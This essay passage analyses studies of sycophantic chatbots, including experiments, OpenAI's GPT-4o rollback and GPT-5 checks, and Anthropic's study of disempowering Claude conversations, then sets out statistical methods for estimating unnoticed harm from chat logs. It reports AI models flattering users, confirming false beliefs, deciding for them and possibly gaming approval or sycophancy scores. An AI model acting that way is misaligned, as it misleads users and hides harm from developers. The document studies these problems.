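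Controlled experiments can measure approval and a possible harm in the same people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, each with about 800 American participants.

In two experiments, participants imagined being a person in one of four conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much sycophancy changed the average answers on seven-point scales. All differences are statistically significant.

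| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
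| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who recorded only the last four rows would have chosen the sycophantic version every time. The effect on repair also appeared in what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

Whether being less willing to apologise is a harm depends on who was at fault. The forum had at least reached a verdict on the imagined conflicts, but in the real ones some participants may have been right not to apologise. The results are also averages for each group, so they don't show that the people who liked the flattery most were the most affected by it.

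A bigger limitation is that the non-sycophantic advice disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with neutral advice in a separate experiment on 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did and considered that person's perspective just as much. These outcomes differ from those in the table, but the result suggests that flattery alone may have a smaller effect than Cheng and colleagues' figures imply.

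Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had been leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. The chatbot apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

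The researchers also tested a version instructed to be more sycophantic. It reduced this moderating effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and weaker evidence suggested that they were less keen to use it again.

This seems to conflict with the preference for HH, but people estimating a tax bill probably want less reassurance than people describing a quarrel do. The extra-sycophantic version was also much more sycophantic than the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked. They suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as users like. If so, a little more flattery could raise approval in one setting and lower it in another, and a developer then couldn't correct for its effect by deducting a fixed amount from every popular model's ratings.

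### Measuring sycophancy directly

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks, and let volunteers try some models early.

In August 2025, OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5 more directly, by checking a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. This method examines what the model wrote, so it can detect flattery that users enjoyed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of sycophantic responses was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o.

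The figures are preliminary and may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of its reward signals. If it used a similar score to check the live responses, the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the score detects, just as the April update may have learned to earn thumbs-up. A sycophancy score is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it can count harmless flattery and miss a wrong dose given in neutral language.

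OpenAI later extended direct checks to conversations with people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

The company has also continued to monitor return visits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the app can be a sign of success, but that users returning daily, weekly or monthly shows ChatGPT is useful. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

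## Disempowering conversations with Claude: approval set against harm

OpenAI's A/B test measured how people reacted to GPT-4o, but not whether the model left them worse off. Checking whether approval is related to harm requires measuring both in the same conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, is probably the closest anyone has come to doing this in ordinary use. It compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a model's judgement of whether each conversation showed signs of what the paper calls disempowerment.

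### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

A chat log rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could disempower the person. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest.

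They also looked for signs in the text that disempowerment had actually occurred, which they call actualised disempowerment.

| Form | What creates the potential | Main signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a doubtful belief, such as that a neighbour is spying through the television | The user acts on a false belief or declares that they are now convinced |
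| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on Claude to say who is right or whether they are a good person | The user adopts Claude's moral view and later disowns it |
| Action distortion | Claude makes personal decisions or writes personal messages for the user | The user follows Claude's guidance and later regrets it |

### How common it was

The main sample was about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 or so for each form of disempowerment potential, from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers read automatic summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

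The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it. All are approximate.

| Form | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

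Newer models may do better. Willison (2026) quotes a later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples based on the situations where this happened most, and its rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. But users wouldn't necessarily get better at recognising bad advice if they received less of it.

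### Approval by type of harm

To compare harm with approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

| Conversations | Thumbs-up rate compared with 79.8% |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential (each of the three forms) | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
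| Signs that the user had adopted and disowned a value judgement | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted on guidance and regretted it | Much lower |

This fits the distinction between noticed and unnoticed harm. In the summaries of reality distortion, users had come to believe in conspiracies against them or in the hidden feelings of someone they were attracted to. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended. Some had lost money or ended relationships. In the summaries of action distortion, users had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". (The phrases in the summaries are illustrative, not exact quotations.) Users tended to approve of the conversation unless they had recognised the harm.

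A thumbs rating is explicit feedback, so the study doesn't directly test reading time or abandonment. But reading time is at best a hint of the user's verdict, which a rating records directly. Users who give a thumbs-up to a conversation that misled them are also unlikely to complain about it or rephrase the question. The study does use one kind of implicit feedback, which is regret that users express in ordinary messages.

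Approval was also a poor guide to the trend. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, but the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose too, most sharply around June 2025. A developer who watched only the ratings would have concluded that Claude was improving, and it may well have been improving at most things. The researchers couldn't tell why disempowerment potential rose. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or Claude may have made fewer simple mistakes, which left fewer of them for users to rate.

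The parallel rise complicates the main comparison. Ratings from June to October 2025 averaged 82.9% thumbs-up, about three points above the figure for the whole period. If most of the conversations with disempowerment potential came from those months, they would look unusually popular even if users liked them no more than other conversations from the same months. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they don't describe a comparison within months. Timing could explain a gap of about three points, but not a much larger one. It can't explain the low ratings for regretted actions, because those actions also became more common over the year, which would have raised their average rating.

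Conversation length could matter too. Many of the summaries describe conversations of 15 to 200 exchanges, and someone who dislikes Claude's answers will probably leave long before that.

The researchers also checked whether subjects became more popular in months when more of their conversations had disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. However, any two quantities that both rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. The researchers also point out that such a correlation could appear even if users disliked disempowering conversations in every subject, as long as they disliked them less in some than in others.

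### Regret is part of the definition

The contrast between false beliefs and regretted actions results partly from how the researchers defined them. They instructed the classifier to count action distortion as having occurred only if the user both acted because of Claude and expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action wasn't really their own choice. The rule for value judgements is similar, but for false beliefs a statement of conviction is enough.

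Someone who sends a message Claude wrote, loses a friend and blames the friend would therefore be classed as "unknown", while someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" would be counted, and is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. So the low approval shows that people who say they regret following the advice also tend to rate the conversation badly. It doesn't show that people turn against a chatbot when its advice goes wrong.

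Measured approval among harmed users could differ greatly from the true rate. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people send a message that Claude wrote, and each loses a friend as a result. A hundred of them return to the chat and blame Claude, and 20% of those give a thumbs-up. Of the 900 who don't blame Claude, 80% give a thumbs-up. The classifier finds only the 100 who complained, so measured approval is 20%, while approval among all 1,000 is 74%.

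The classifier also examined only the part of each conversation before the rated message, so it could not detect regret that came later. If a user gave a thumbs-up as soon as Claude wrote a reply to an ex-partner, then sent it and regretted it the next morning, they would still count as satisfied.

The high approval for disempowerment potential also results partly from how severity is rated. Under its instructions, the classifier should treat a user's objections as a reason to lower the severity rating, since someone who argues with Claude is still thinking for themselves. This is a reasonable way to measure independence, but it means that users in the conversations rated most severe are unusually agreeable. People who agree with a chatbot are more likely to approve of it, regardless of how it affects them.

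Voiced regret is still worth looking for because, unlike a long reading time or a closed window, it can show both what went wrong and which message caused it. But it is rare. The December sample contained about 270 conversations with signs of actualised action distortion, compared with 13,172 that had moderate or severe potential for it. Other users may also have been harmed. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who complained in a new chat, told a friend, or took years to realise what had happened.

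Users can also feel regret when a response did no harm. A user might immediately regret sending an honest message that ended a bad relationship, then be glad of it a month later.

### Can a classifier recognise harm?

All of these comparisons depend on a model's ratings of the conversations. To check those ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three forms of disempowerment potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to Claude. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly on 74% of the 350 labels and was within one level on 96%.

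The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with four levels, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The comparison with approval depends on the line between "mild" and "moderate", and neither figure shows how often Opus 4.5 put a conversation on the wrong side of that line.

Even a low rate of false alarms can account for much of a rare category. The December sample had about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, roughly 1% of those that Opus 4.5 examined. If it had wrongly labelled just one in 200 of the others as severe, almost half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. The initial filter made the opposite error. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate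 or severe.

The researchers tested the labels for actualised disempowerment even less. They adjusted their instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They found no real examples for value judgements, so the low approval in that category depends on a label that was never checked against one.

They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. This shows that false alarms were a small share of all conversations, but they could still be a large share of the flagged ones. In December, the classifier flagged signs of actualised reality distortion in about 720 of 1.5 million conversations. Even if all 720 were mistakes, the false alarm rate would be only 0.048%.

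Purely random errors would make the flagged conversations look more like average ones, so they would tend to hide differences in approval. Systematic errors are more worrying. Suppose a woman calls her husband controlling and frightening, and Claude agrees that this is abuse. Opus 4.5, the classifier, has only her account. If it is accurate, Claude's agreement may have helped her, and her thumbs-up is deserved. If it isn't, Claude may have helped to end a marriage over a misunderstanding. Under the instructions, a belief must actually be false to count as actualised reality distortion, but a classifier can't check this for private matters like hers. It can more reliably judge claims that contradict settled science.

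The study also covers only some kinds of harm. The filter removed plain factual questions, so it would probably have discarded a patient's question about a painkiller dose. If it had kept the question, Opus 4.5 would have had to spot the wrong dose itself, and it might have made the same mistake as the Claude model that gave the answer. The filter also removed users with malicious intent, which excluded many cases in which a satisfied user harms someone else.

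### Users who want to defer

Some users may have approved of these conversations because they got what they wanted and were no worse off. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Anthropic stresses in its summary that users were not passively manipulated. They asked questions such as "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers with little objection.

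Someone who dreads writing to an estranged brother might gladly let Claude do it and be happy with the result. Under the researchers' definition, deferring to Claude in this way is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values.

An example from another part of the study suggests that little may be at stake in a response classed as disempowering. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts, with a model's help, to tempt Claude into disempowering responses. In one, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The researchers give two sample responses, both of which recommend stopping work to eat. One is written as a series of orders, and the researchers present it as supporting disempowerment. The other adds that users know their own situation best. It is hard to see how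 the orders would leave a hungry person worse off.

Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses during training, gave the orders the higher score. But across all 360 prompts, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses barely changed how often the chosen response was disempowering. The scores therefore showed no strong preference for disempowerment, even though users' raw ratings might suggest one. This is somewhat reassuring about this preference model, but not about a reward based directly on thumbs ratings, like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training.

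A wish to defer explains users' approval better when they handed Claude a decision, which people can do knowingly, than when Claude led them to believe something false. A user who thinks the neighbours are spying may want Claude to agree, but presumably doesn't want to be wrong about that. Approval of actualised reality distortion is therefore the stronger evidence that ratings can fail to reflect harm, provided the classifier correctly identified which beliefs were false.

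For decisions and moral judgements, the ratings are inconclusive because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that handed the decision back to them. The abstract of *Who's in Charge?* is rightly cautious, describing the ratings as "possibly suggesting" a tension between what users prefer in the short term and what empowers them in the long term. The paper's lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning goes further and describes them as "revealing" one.

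Anthropic could randomly assign some users to get direct instructions from Claude and others to get help with making their own decision, then ask both groups a month later whether they were glad of what they did. This would reveal regrets that people never mention to Claude but, like any survey of users, it would miss false beliefs that users still held.

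## A worked chat log: can the rate of harm be identified?

Sharma and colleagues could compare approval with harm because a classifier had labelled every conversation. A developer without such labels has only a record of what users did. The invented log below illustrates how much the developer could learn about the rate of harm from that record.

The log contains 100,000 responses to questions about medicine doses. The developer counts a reaction whenever the user rephrased the question or left. This happened after 10,500 responses, or 10.5% of them.

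### The noticing model

Four quantities determine the reaction rate:

- h is the share of responses that are harmful.
- n is the chance that a user notices the harm in a harmful response.
- a is the chance that a user reacts after noticing harm.
- b is the chance that a user reacts otherwise, for example because the answer was too long or because they had what they needed.

Users notice harm in a share h × n of all responses and react to those with probability a. They react to the rest with probability b. The overall rate is therefore:

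P(reaction) = hn × a + (1 − hn) × b = b + hn(a − b)

Suppose the developer somehow knows that a is 0.6 and b is 0.1. Very different rates of harm still fit the log.

| Harm rate (h) | Noticing rate (n) | Reaction rate | Harmful responses that users didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 10.5% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 10.5% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 10.5% | 9,000 |

The log fixes the product of h and n at 1%, so h could be anything from 1% to 100%, however many responses the log contains. If the developer didn't know b, h could even be zero, because all the reactions could have been ordinary ones.

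When users never notice a harm, n is zero and the formula reduces to b. Suppose 1% of responses contain an error that every user notices and another 5% contain an error that no user notices. The reaction rate is again 10.5%, and it would be the same without the unnoticed errors.

It is optimistic to assume, as the model does, that users who miss an error react as often as users who got a good answer. A confident wrong answer might reassure people more than a careful correct one. Unnoticed harm would then lower the reaction rate, and the log would look better as unnoticed errors became more common.

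### Why the search method fails here

Subtracting b from the reaction rate and dividing by a − b leaves h × n. This has the same form as the examination hypothesis, with harm in place of relevance and noticing in place of attention. Search engines can separate relevance from attention by moving results between ranks. Similarly, a chat developer could try keeping the response the same while changing how likely users are to notice an error.

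For example, the app might add a reminder to check the leaflet to a random half of its answers about painkillers and to all of its answers about antibiotics. Suppose h × n for painkillers is 1% without the reminder and 2% with it, so the reminder must double the noticing rate. If h × n for antibiotics is also 2%, the two kinds of answer seem to be equally harmful. The connected-graph theorem applies here because the painkiller answers link the two conditions. As in search, it would give only relative rates. The 1% for painkillers without the reminder could mean that 2% of answers are harmful and users notice half of them, or that 10% are harmful and users notice a tenth.

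The comparison works only if users' chance of noticing an error depends on whether they see the reminder and not on the kind of error. Suppose the painkiller errors are blatant, such as ten times the right dose, and users who see the reminder notice 80% of them. The antibiotic errors are subtle, and these users notice only 10%. If 2.5% of painkiller answers and 20% of antibiotic answers are harmful, h × n is 2% for both. Applying the theorem would then give both the same rate of harm, although antibiotic answers are harmful eight times as often.

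The method recovers the rate of harm multiplied by the rate at which users notice it, much as click models recover perceived relevance. If every response has its own noticing rate, the log resembles the extreme dataset that Chen and colleagues describe, in which every item has its own bias factor. A developer who fixes whatever users react to will tend to remove the blatant errors first, which lowers the average noticing rate of the remaining errors.

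### Randomising the responses

A randomised test removes confounding, but it measures how a new version changes users' reactions, so it still can't separate the rate of harm from the rate at which users notice it. Suppose 2% of the old version's responses are harmful and users notice half of them, while 5% of the new version's responses are harmful but, because the errors are subtler, users notice only a tenth. The reaction rate falls from 10.5% to 10.25%. With enough users, the test would reliably detect this fall, even though the rate of harm had more than doubled.

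Recording how users fare later would help, but it still would not show how many people the new version had harmed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an A/B test in which half of the users shown each version click. The change might have affected nobody, or it might have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. We can't tell which from the data, because each user sees only one version.

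Kallus works out the range of answers that the data allow. Let x₀ and x₁ be the shares of people with a good outcome under the old and new versions. Then:

max(0, x₀ − x₁) ≤ share made worse off ≤ min(x₀, 1 − x₁)

Suppose 90% of patients are well a month after using the old version and 92% after using the new one. The average has improved, but the new version could have harmed between 0% and 8% of patients.

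Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them have healthy kidneys, and the share of this group who are well rises from 92% to 100% with the new version. Among those with weak kidneys, the share falls from 88% to 84%. The new version can't have harmed anyone in the first group, since they are all well. It must have harmed at least 4% of the second group and could have harmed up to 16%. Overall, it harmed between 2% and 8% of patients, even though it appeared better than the old version.

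### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes such as hospital admissions don't depend on whether the user noticed an error, so they can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the chat log. But people also fall ill for other reasons, so a developer would need a comparison group, such as patients who see the AI's answers only after a pharmacist has corrected them.

Suppose 2% of patients develop kidney trouble within a month anyway, and a wrong dose raises the risk to 6%. If 1% of the uncorrected answers are wrong, the two groups will have rates of 2.04% and 2%. For this difference to be twice its standard error, each group would need about a million patients. If 10% of the uncorrected answers were wrong, about 11,000 patients per group would be enough.

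The result would again be a product, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points could mean that 1% of answers each added four points of risk, or that 4% each added one. This ambiguity matters less than the confusion between h and n, because the product is the total amount of injury, which a developer would want to know anyway. The greater difficulty is practical, since most chat services can't link a conversation to medical records, and harm to someone outside the conversation is even harder to trace.

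### Combining several signals

A log contains more than one signal, and medical statisticians have a method for combining imperfect tests when nobody knows who is ill. A latent-class model assumes that every case belongs to one of several hidden groups, and it estimates the size of each group from the pattern of test results. With harmful and harmless responses as the groups and three yes-or-no signals, the model is:

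P(s₁, s₂, s₃) = h × P(s₁ | harmful) × P(s₂ | harmful) × P(s₃ | harmful) + (1 − h) × P(s₁ | harmless) × P(s₂ | harmless) × P(s₃ | harmless)

Two signals are too few to identify h. They can occur in four combinations, whose shares add up to 100%, so the log gives only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (h and the rate of each signal in each group). With three signals, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

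Matching the counts isn't always enough, but Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved that three yes-or-no signals identify two groups in almost all cases. One exception is when a signal is equally common in both groups. The model also doesn't determine which group is harmful, so the developer has to decide that separately.

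The proof requires the signals to be independent within each group. Among users who received a harmful response, for example, those who rephrase must be no more likely than the others to scroll back up. This is implausible because both actions depend on whether the user noticed the harm.

Suppose the signals are scrolling back, pausing for over a minute and rephrasing. Each occurs 60% of the time when users notice harm and 10% of the time otherwise, independently of the others. All three signals follow 315 of the 100,000 responses in every row of the table above, and the count for each other combination is also the same in every row. The model will fit perfectly and split the responses into two groups, one with 1% of them and the other with 99%. The smaller group contains only the harmful responses that users noticed.

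This is still useful, because the model has estimated a, b and h × n, so the developer doesn't have to assume them. But adding a third group for unnoticed harm would not help, because unnoticed harm and harmless responses produce the same pattern of signals. Allman and colleagues point out that when two groups do this, their sizes can change freely as long as the total stays fixed.

Medical tests that tend to make the same mistakes cause a similar problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated results for four tests, two of which tended to agree on ill people even when both were wrong. A model that assumed the tests erred independently tended to overestimate the share of ill people those two tests detected and to underestimate how common the illness was.

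The usual checks of the model's fit identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged another pair at least 49% of the time. They detected that something was wrong in 65% to 74% of cases. In the chat example they would detect nothing, because the model fits the data exactly.

A signal that does not come from the user, such as an automatic check of the dose, would be more useful than a fourth trace of the user's reaction. But errors that are hard for a patient to spot may also be hard for software to spot, which would again violate the independence assumption.

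### Bounding the rate

A developer who can't find the exact rate of harm may still be able to find a range. Economists faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services had tested few people, mostly those with symptoms. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used data from Illinois, where about 0.5% of the population had been tested by 6 April 2020. They calculated that, under weak assumptions, infection rates from 0.1% to 51.7% fitted the data. They note that a lower limit is easy to find, but it is hard to find an upper limit that is both believable and informative.

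The same reasoning applies to the chat log if a pharmacist checks all 10,500 responses that users reacted to. Let R be the share of responses with a reaction and q the share of those that turn out to be harmful. The pharmacist knows nothing about the other responses, which could all be harmless or all harmful:

qR ≤ h ≤ qR + (1 − R)

Manski and Molinari lowered the upper limit by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. The equivalent assumption here is that responses without a reaction are no more likely to be harmful than those with one, which lowers the upper limit to q.

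| True harm rate | Harmful responses among the 10,500 | Range with no assumption | Range with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 0.6% to 90.1% | 0.6% to 5.7% |
| 2% | 700 | 0.7% to 90.2% | 0.7% to 6.7% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 1.5% to 91.0% | 1.5% to 14.3% |

The pharmacist's counts differ between rows even though the reaction rates are the same. Users who miss an error still react 10% of the time for other reasons, so the pile includes some unnoticed harm. If the developer could be sure of that 10%, they could calculate h exactly from the pharmacist's count.

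The assumption behind the narrower range was reasonable for COVID-19, since people with symptoms were more likely to get a test, but it is less reliable in chat. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, users notice a tenth of the errors, and those who miss one are so reassured that they react only 2% of the time. Harmful responses then get a reaction 7.8% of the time and harmless ones 10%. The pharmacist would find 780 harmful responses among the 9,780 that got a reaction and would set the upper limit at 8.0%, below the true rate of 10%.

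The upper limit also depends on which quantity the analyst makes assumptions about. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative test were infected anyway. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this assumption kept the upper limit on prevalence at 40% or more regardless of the data. He instead assumed that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections among the people tested, a range with support in the medical literature, and got considerably lower upper limits.

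A chat developer could similarly assume a range for n. If users notice between 20% and 80% of harmful errors, and h × n is 1%, then h is between 1.25% and 5%. The developer could base this range on experiments like Denecke and Gabarron's survey, which asked people to judge answers with known errors. But researchers chose those errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes in use.

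### Auditing a random sample

The most direct solution is an audited sample, in which someone judges the harm of randomly chosen logged responses without using user behaviour. Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 of the 100,000 responses and finds 20 harmful ones. The estimated harm rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which excludes both 1% and 10%. The developer can then divide the product, 1%, by the harm rate, 2%, to estimate that n is 0.5, meaning that users notice half of the errors.

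A pharmacist auditing the log can identify a dangerous dose in the text but not whether the patient took it, so the audit measures harmful advice rather than injuries. Pharmacists also miss some harmful answers. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that if a test's accuracy is known only within a range, so is the prevalence of the illness. If the pharmacist raises no false alarms, catches between 70% and 95% of harmful answers, and flags 2% of the answers, the true rate is between 2.1% and 2.9%, before allowing for random error.

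Audits need more checks when harm is rare. To estimate the rate of harm with a standard error of a fifth of its true value, a developer needs about 1,200 checks if 2% of responses are harmful and about 25,000 if 0.1% are. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of models that seldom fail, where 2,000 trials typically produce no failures. That result only shows that the true rate is probably below 0.15%.

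Analysts can save effort by checking suspicious responses more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses an automatic risk score to decide which posts to sample, but never as evidence that a post breaks the rules. Analysts can make this correction with inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is now the chance that a post entered the sample.

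User reactions could serve as the risk score, but they would help only slightly in the invented log because they are too common after harmless responses and too rare after harmful ones. With a true harm rate of 2%, the best split of 1,000 checks takes about 200 from responses with a reaction and 800 from the rest. This lowers the standard error from 0.44 to 0.42 percentage points.

### Stretching an audit with predictions

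Developers can also combine an audit with predictions for the responses that nobody checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the audited sample to measure how far the predictions are off on average, and then subtract that error:

estimate = average prediction in the unaudited log − average of (prediction − truth) in the audited sample

Suppose an AI judge flags 2.6% of the unaudited responses as harmful. In the audited sample of 1,000 responses, it flags 26, while the pharmacist finds 20 harmful. The judge therefore overestimates the rate of harm by 0.6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 2.0%. The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate, but the audited responses must come from the same population as the rest, and the developer must not have trained the judge on them.

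Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than the audit alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the predictions by a weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With m audited and M unaudited responses, the best weight for estimating an average is:

λ = Cov(truth, prediction) / [(1 + m/M) × Var(prediction)]

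The closer the predictions are to the truth, the more they help. The table compares two kinds of prediction in the invented log, with a harm rate of 2% and 1,000 audited responses. The AI judge detects 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Predictions | Correlation with harm | Best weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (audit only) | n/a | n/a | 0.44 points |
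| User reactions, weight of 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.02 points |
| User reactions, best weight | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.44 points |
| AI judge, best weight | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.32 points |

Using the judge improves the estimate almost as much as doubling the number of pharmacist's checks. User reactions barely improve it, even though the log has 99,000 unaudited responses, and treating the reactions as full predictions more than doubles the error.

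### Correcting an imperfect detector

If a developer already knows how often a detector makes mistakes, there is a simpler correction. Let p be the share of responses that it flags, s the share of harmful responses that it flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless ones that it flags (its false alarm rate). Then p = hs + (1 − h)f, which rearranges to:

h = (p − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The noticing model is a special case in which user reactions are the detector. Users react to harmless responses with probability b and to harmful ones with probability b + n(a − b), so the correction's denominator is the difference, n(a − b).

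The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, determines how reliable the correction is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that random error is proportional to 1/J. In the invented log, J is 0.5 if users notice every error and 0.05 if they notice a tenth of them. That drop raises the standard error of h from about 0.2 points to 1.9, even if the developer knows a, b and n exactly. If users notice nothing, J is zero and the formula divides by zero.

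A developer might measure n once, in an audit of the old version, and reuse it for later ones. In the earlier example of a randomised test, the old version's noticing rate was 50%, which gives a J of 0.25. With that J, the new version's reaction rate of 10.25% gives a harm rate of 0.0025 / 0.25 = 1%. Harm would seem to have fallen from 2% to 1%, when it had actually risen to 5%.

Fiedler found errors of this kind when using AI judges to compare two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

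*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) provides a real example of a detector with no sensitivity. It studied a deployed assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The assistant's quality gate flagged none of a batch of 100 automatically generated test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as problems with confirming an order. With zero sensitivity and no false alarms, the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

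Some of the evidence existed in that case. The AI judge that scored the transcripts had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate didn't use those notes because it was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed checks. The developers could fix this by connecting the judge's notes to the gate. A similar fix might reveal harm that users notice but have no easy way to report, though it would not reveal harm they never noticed.

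### Rare harm and false alarms

When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, as they are when heavy users are flagged to find delusional ones. For example, if one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 50% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, only about 1 in 200 flagged responses is harmful.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,990 |
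| Total | 100,000 | 10,040 |

About one flagged response in 200 is harmful. That is still five times the rate in the whole log, so the detector is useful for choosing what to review. A pharmacist who checks 1,000 flagged responses would expect to find five harmful ones, compared with one in 1,000 responses chosen at random. The other 50 harmful responses have no flag, so reviewing only flagged responses would miss them.

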